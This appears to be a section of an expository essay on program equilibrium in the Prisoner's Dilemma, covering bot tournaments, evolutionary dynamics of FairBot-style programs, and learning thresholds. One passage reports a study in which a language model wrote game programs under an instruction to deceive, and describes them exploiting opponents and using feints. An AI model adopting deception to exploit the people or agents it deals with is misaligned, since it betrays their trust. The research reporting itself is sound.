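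The contest is weak evidence about what careful players would choose. The programs had to be in Scheme, a language that many members did not know, and several entrants said they had submitted something simple for lack of time. The prize rewarded beating others as well as scoring points. Quinn's program waited nine seconds so that any opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1. Quinn gained nothing from this except a better position in the ranking.

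But the results expose a gap in the equilibrium argument. FairBot is a best reply to FairBot, yet hardly anyone submitted a program like it. Against a field of programs that toss a coin or always cooperate, the best reply is to defect.

A 2014 LessWrong tournament had a very different result. Its 11 programs could simulate each other, but they played 100-round matches, and low scorers dropped out after each stage. In 963 of 1,000 runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated throughout. All three used simulation to check whether the opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. DefectBot never survived the first stage. Repetition alone can support cooperation, so the contest can't show how much the simulations contributed. It does show that entrants could write working conditional cooperators when the format rewarded them.

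### Drift away from FairBot

A reader of the LessWrong post that announced the modal agents objected that a population made up entirely of FairBots would not stay that way. CooperateBot gets 2 against FairBot, the same as another FairBot would, so CooperateBots can accumulate by chance. Once there are enough of them, DefectBots can exploit them, and the reader expected the population to end in mutual defection. CliqueBot does not have this weakness, because it defects against every altered copy, which lowers the mutant's score.

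With the standard payoffs, one can calculate how far the drift has to go. Let f, c and d be the shares of FairBots, CooperateBots and DefectBots in a population that contains nothing else. If opponents meet at random, the average payoffs are:

- FairBot: 2 − d
- CooperateBot: 2 − 2d
- DefectBot: 1 + 2c

DefectBot does better than FairBot if 2c + d is above 1. Since the three shares add up to 1, this happens exactly when CooperateBots outnumber FairBots. Drift is therefore harmless until about half the population cooperates unconditionally. With 30% FairBots, 60% CooperateBots and 10% DefectBots, DefectBot averages 2.2, FairBot 1.9 and CooperateBot 1.8.

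Defectors can get in, as the objection says, but these payoffs don't imply that the process ends in defection. As long as there are any DefectBots, CooperateBot does worse than FairBot, so the defectors drive out the CooperateBots they depend on. Once FairBots outnumber CooperateBots again, DefectBot does worse than FairBot and declines. Defection would last only if FairBots died out during the invasion, which could happen in a small population, and mutation was slow to bring them back.

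PrudentBot offers some protection because it defects against CooperateBot. The objector replied that a population of PrudentBots can drift first into FairBots, with which PrudentBots cooperate, and then into CooperateBots. That is possible, but CooperateBot gets a payoff of 0 against every remaining PrudentBot, so it is at a disadvantage until the PrudentBots are gone. This protection is a reason to defect against CooperateBot, apart from the extra point gained by doing so.

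### Eight programs in one population

Duclaux and colleagues studied a larger population, the eight programs from their transparency experiments. The payoffs are again 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of the standard 3, 2, 1 and 0, but here each program reads its opponent's full code. Three of the programs (DBot, OBot and EBot) come from the 2013 tournament. The last three columns show what each program gets against CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC, the bounded FairBot.

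| Program | Rule | Against CooperateBot | Against TitForTatBot | Against DUPOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | Always defects | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot | 3 | −1 | −1* |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 2 | 3 | 0 |
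| EBot | Cooperates if the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or EBot | 3 | −1 | −1* |
| DUPOC | Cooperates if it proves that the opponent cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CUPOD | Defects if it proves that the opponent defects | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The two starred outcomes depend on the bounded consistency problem. The table assumes that DUPOC can't find the proof it needs, so it defects while DBot and EBot cooperate.

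Duclaux and colleagues calculated every equilibrium of the game in which each player chooses one of these eight programs, possibly at random. The equilibria fall into three groups. In one, the players always cooperate and get 2 each. In another, they always defect and get 0 each.

The remaining group has one equilibrium, in which each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third and EBot a sixth. EBot exploits CooperateBot, and OBot exploits EBot. OBot scores 0 against a copy of itself, while CooperateBot scores 2 against OBot, so none of the three can displace the other two. Both players cooperate in 11 of 18 matches, and each scores 1.5 on average.

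In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9, and DUPOC is the only program that appears in all of these equilibria. In equilibrium, switching to DefectBot or OBot must not earn a player more than 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the other two cooperative programs, so CooperateBot's probability can be at most 2/3. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot and 3 from TitForTatBot, so twice CooperateBot's probability plus three times TitForTatBot's can be at most 2. The largest combined probability that satisfies both conditions is 8/9, with CooperateBot at 2/3 and TitForTatBot at 2/9. DUPOC, which no program can exploit, must make up the rest.

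Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in games, to find out which equilibrium a population would reach. Programs meet at random, and a program's share grows when its average payoff is above the population's average and shrinks when it is below. The researchers started from many randomly chosen mixtures of the eight programs, and every run ended in full cooperation. In some runs only DUPOC survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, since the three do equally well together.

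Repeating the analysis with sets of seven, ten and twelve programs produced the same three groups of equilibria. All the sampled populations reached full cooperation in the seven- and twelve-program sets, and 97.5% did in the ten-program set. The ten-program set adds CupodTrollBot and a counterpart that targets DUPOC instead of CUPOD.

If DUPOC can find the proofs in the starred cases, 95.9% of the populations drawn from the original eight programs still reach full cooperation. But DBot and EBot then get 2 from DUPOC instead of −1, and still get 3 from CooperateBot, so a mixture of CooperateBots and DUPOCs no longer keeps them out.

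These simulations partly answer the drift objection, because defectors did not end up dominant even though some starting populations must have contained many easily exploited programs. But the objection is about chance fluctuations and new programs, and replicator dynamics includes neither. A population that ends with many CooperateBots could still drift past the two-thirds limit.

The outcome also depends on which programs are in the starting population. DUPOC made up an eighth of the random starting mixtures on average, but nobody seems to have submitted it in 2013. The eight programs also do not include CliqueBots, which could divide a population into groups that cooperate only among themselves.

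### Programs written by language models

Language models can write programs far faster than tournament entrants, so researchers no longer have to choose the set of programs by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand strategic code. They gave 12 models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against CooperateBot.

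The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their names. Mistral Small was right only 40% of the time when it answered immediately, worse than a coin toss, but 80% when it reasoned step by step first. All the models had more trouble with strategies that use random numbers.

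This task is easier than the one the theory requires. The strategies respond to an opponent's past moves rather than its code, and CooperateBot is the simplest possible opponent. The matches that misled experts were between programs that reason about each other. But the models were from 2025, and newer ones have since worked out such matches in Lean.

In the main experiment, Kimi K2, an open-weights model, wrote the programs for both players. Each run had ten stages. At each stage, the model described a strategy for each player in words and then implemented it in Python, after seeing the opponent's program from the previous stage. The two programs then played ten rounds of a game, and each could read the other's current code as it ran. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the players one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or maximise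 it using deception where that helps.

They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. In the Coin Game, a player gains 1 for taking a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one, so a player cooperates by collecting only their own colour.

Players of all three kinds generally got their highest payoffs against the cooperative ones. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative players only moderately, and the deceptive players didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used GPT-4o to judge the programs. By its judgements, cooperative players mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, while deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. One deceptive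 player in the Coin Game wrote a program that tried each possible move, simulated a greedy reply, and picked the move with the best result.

The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The model that wrote them still responded to its opponents, and GPT-4o judged fewer than 10% of later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's earlier submissions. But the model now responded between stages, instead of the program responding during play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on versions of tit for tat.

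This experiment is not good evidence that reading code produces cooperation, because the players meet for ten rounds, and tit for tat works in repeated play without access to source code. A one-shot version, where a program can base its choice only on the other program's code, would be a much better test of program equilibrium.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs of the three kinds of player. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive population were both stable, so the result depended on the initial mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. This is a generous use of the term, because the analysis compares only three instructions given to one model, while a player in a program game could submit any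 program.

### Selfish learners and the coupling threshold

Players can also learn by making small adjustments, as neural networks do in training. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier experiment in which reinforcement-learning agents that could see each other's internal workings did not reach cooperative equilibria. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) gives a condition under which such learners move towards cooperation.

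Each player in their model chooses parameters instead of writing a program. In the simplest version, Row chooses a number x and Column a number y, both between −5 and 5, and a fixed rule turns the two numbers into moves:

- Row cooperates with probability σ(x + γy).
- Column cooperates with probability σ(y + γx).

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. It equals 1/2 when z is 0 and approaches 1 as z grows. The coupling γ sets how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's number. If γ is 0, there is no such dependence, and the game is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

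Both players start near 0 and repeatedly move their own number a little in whichever direction raises their own payoff, a method called gradient ascent. With the standard payoffs, Row's average payoff is

1 + 2 × (probability that Column cooperates) − (probability that Row cooperates).

At the starting point, σ rises by 1/4 for each unit of its input. If Row raises x by a small amount h, Row's own probability of cooperating rises by h/4 and Column's rises by γh/4. Row's payoff therefore changes by

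2γh/4 − h/4 = (2γ − 1)h/4.

This is positive if γ is above 1/2. Each player then gains by raising their number, and both move towards cooperation, although neither cares about the other's payoff. If γ is below 1/2, each gains by lowering their number, and both move towards defection. The limit of 1/2 on ε for the ε-grounded FairBot comes from the same payoffs. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and the opponent's cooperation raises it by 2, so cooperating is worthwhile if the opponent matches at least half of it.

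For other symmetric games, let T, R, P and S again be the payoffs that are 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the standard game. Todorov and colleagues proved that the threshold is

γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S),

as long as the denominator is positive. A Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 has a threshold of 3/7. In a harsher version, where T is 6 and P is 2, it is 5/7. The researchers tried 100 values of γ between 0 and 1.5 in four games, with 20 random starts for each value, and the learners switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted points.

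The threshold describes only the direction in which learning begins and doesn't guarantee that the players end up in an equilibrium. Suppose γ is 0.7 and both players have reached the maximum of 5, where they almost always cooperate and get 2 each. Column's probability of cooperating is so close to 1 that it barely falls when Row lowers x a little. If Row lowers x to −4.7, Row cooperates only 23% of the time while Column still cooperates 85% of the time, and Row gets about 2.46. Small steps never lead Row to this value of x, because Row's payoff falls before it rises. Todorov and colleagues therefore check each end point separately by holding one player's number fixed and trying the whole range for the other.

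Full cooperation passes this test with the standard payoffs when γ is 1. The inputs x + y and y + x are then equal, so both players always cooperate with the same probability, and each does best by making that probability as high as possible. Todorov and colleagues mostly used a γ of 1.5, and full cooperation was also an equilibrium at that value.

But a strong coupling also takes away the option to defect. With γ at 1.5 and Column choosing 5, Row still cooperates 92% of the time after choosing −5, the least cooperative number available. In a program game, Row could submit DefectBot. Part of the cooperation in this model therefore comes from a rule that the players can't change.

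Todorov and colleagues loosened that rule by letting a small neural network turn the parameters into moves. The network weights the player's own number by α and the opponent's by β, and the ratio β/α replaces γ in the threshold. When the players could also learn these weights, the outcome depended on the starting values. Players that started with a ratio of 1.5 reached high payoffs, but those that started with both weights at zero did not reliably learn to cooperate, even though the network could represent cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues' networks had the same difficulty without pretraining.
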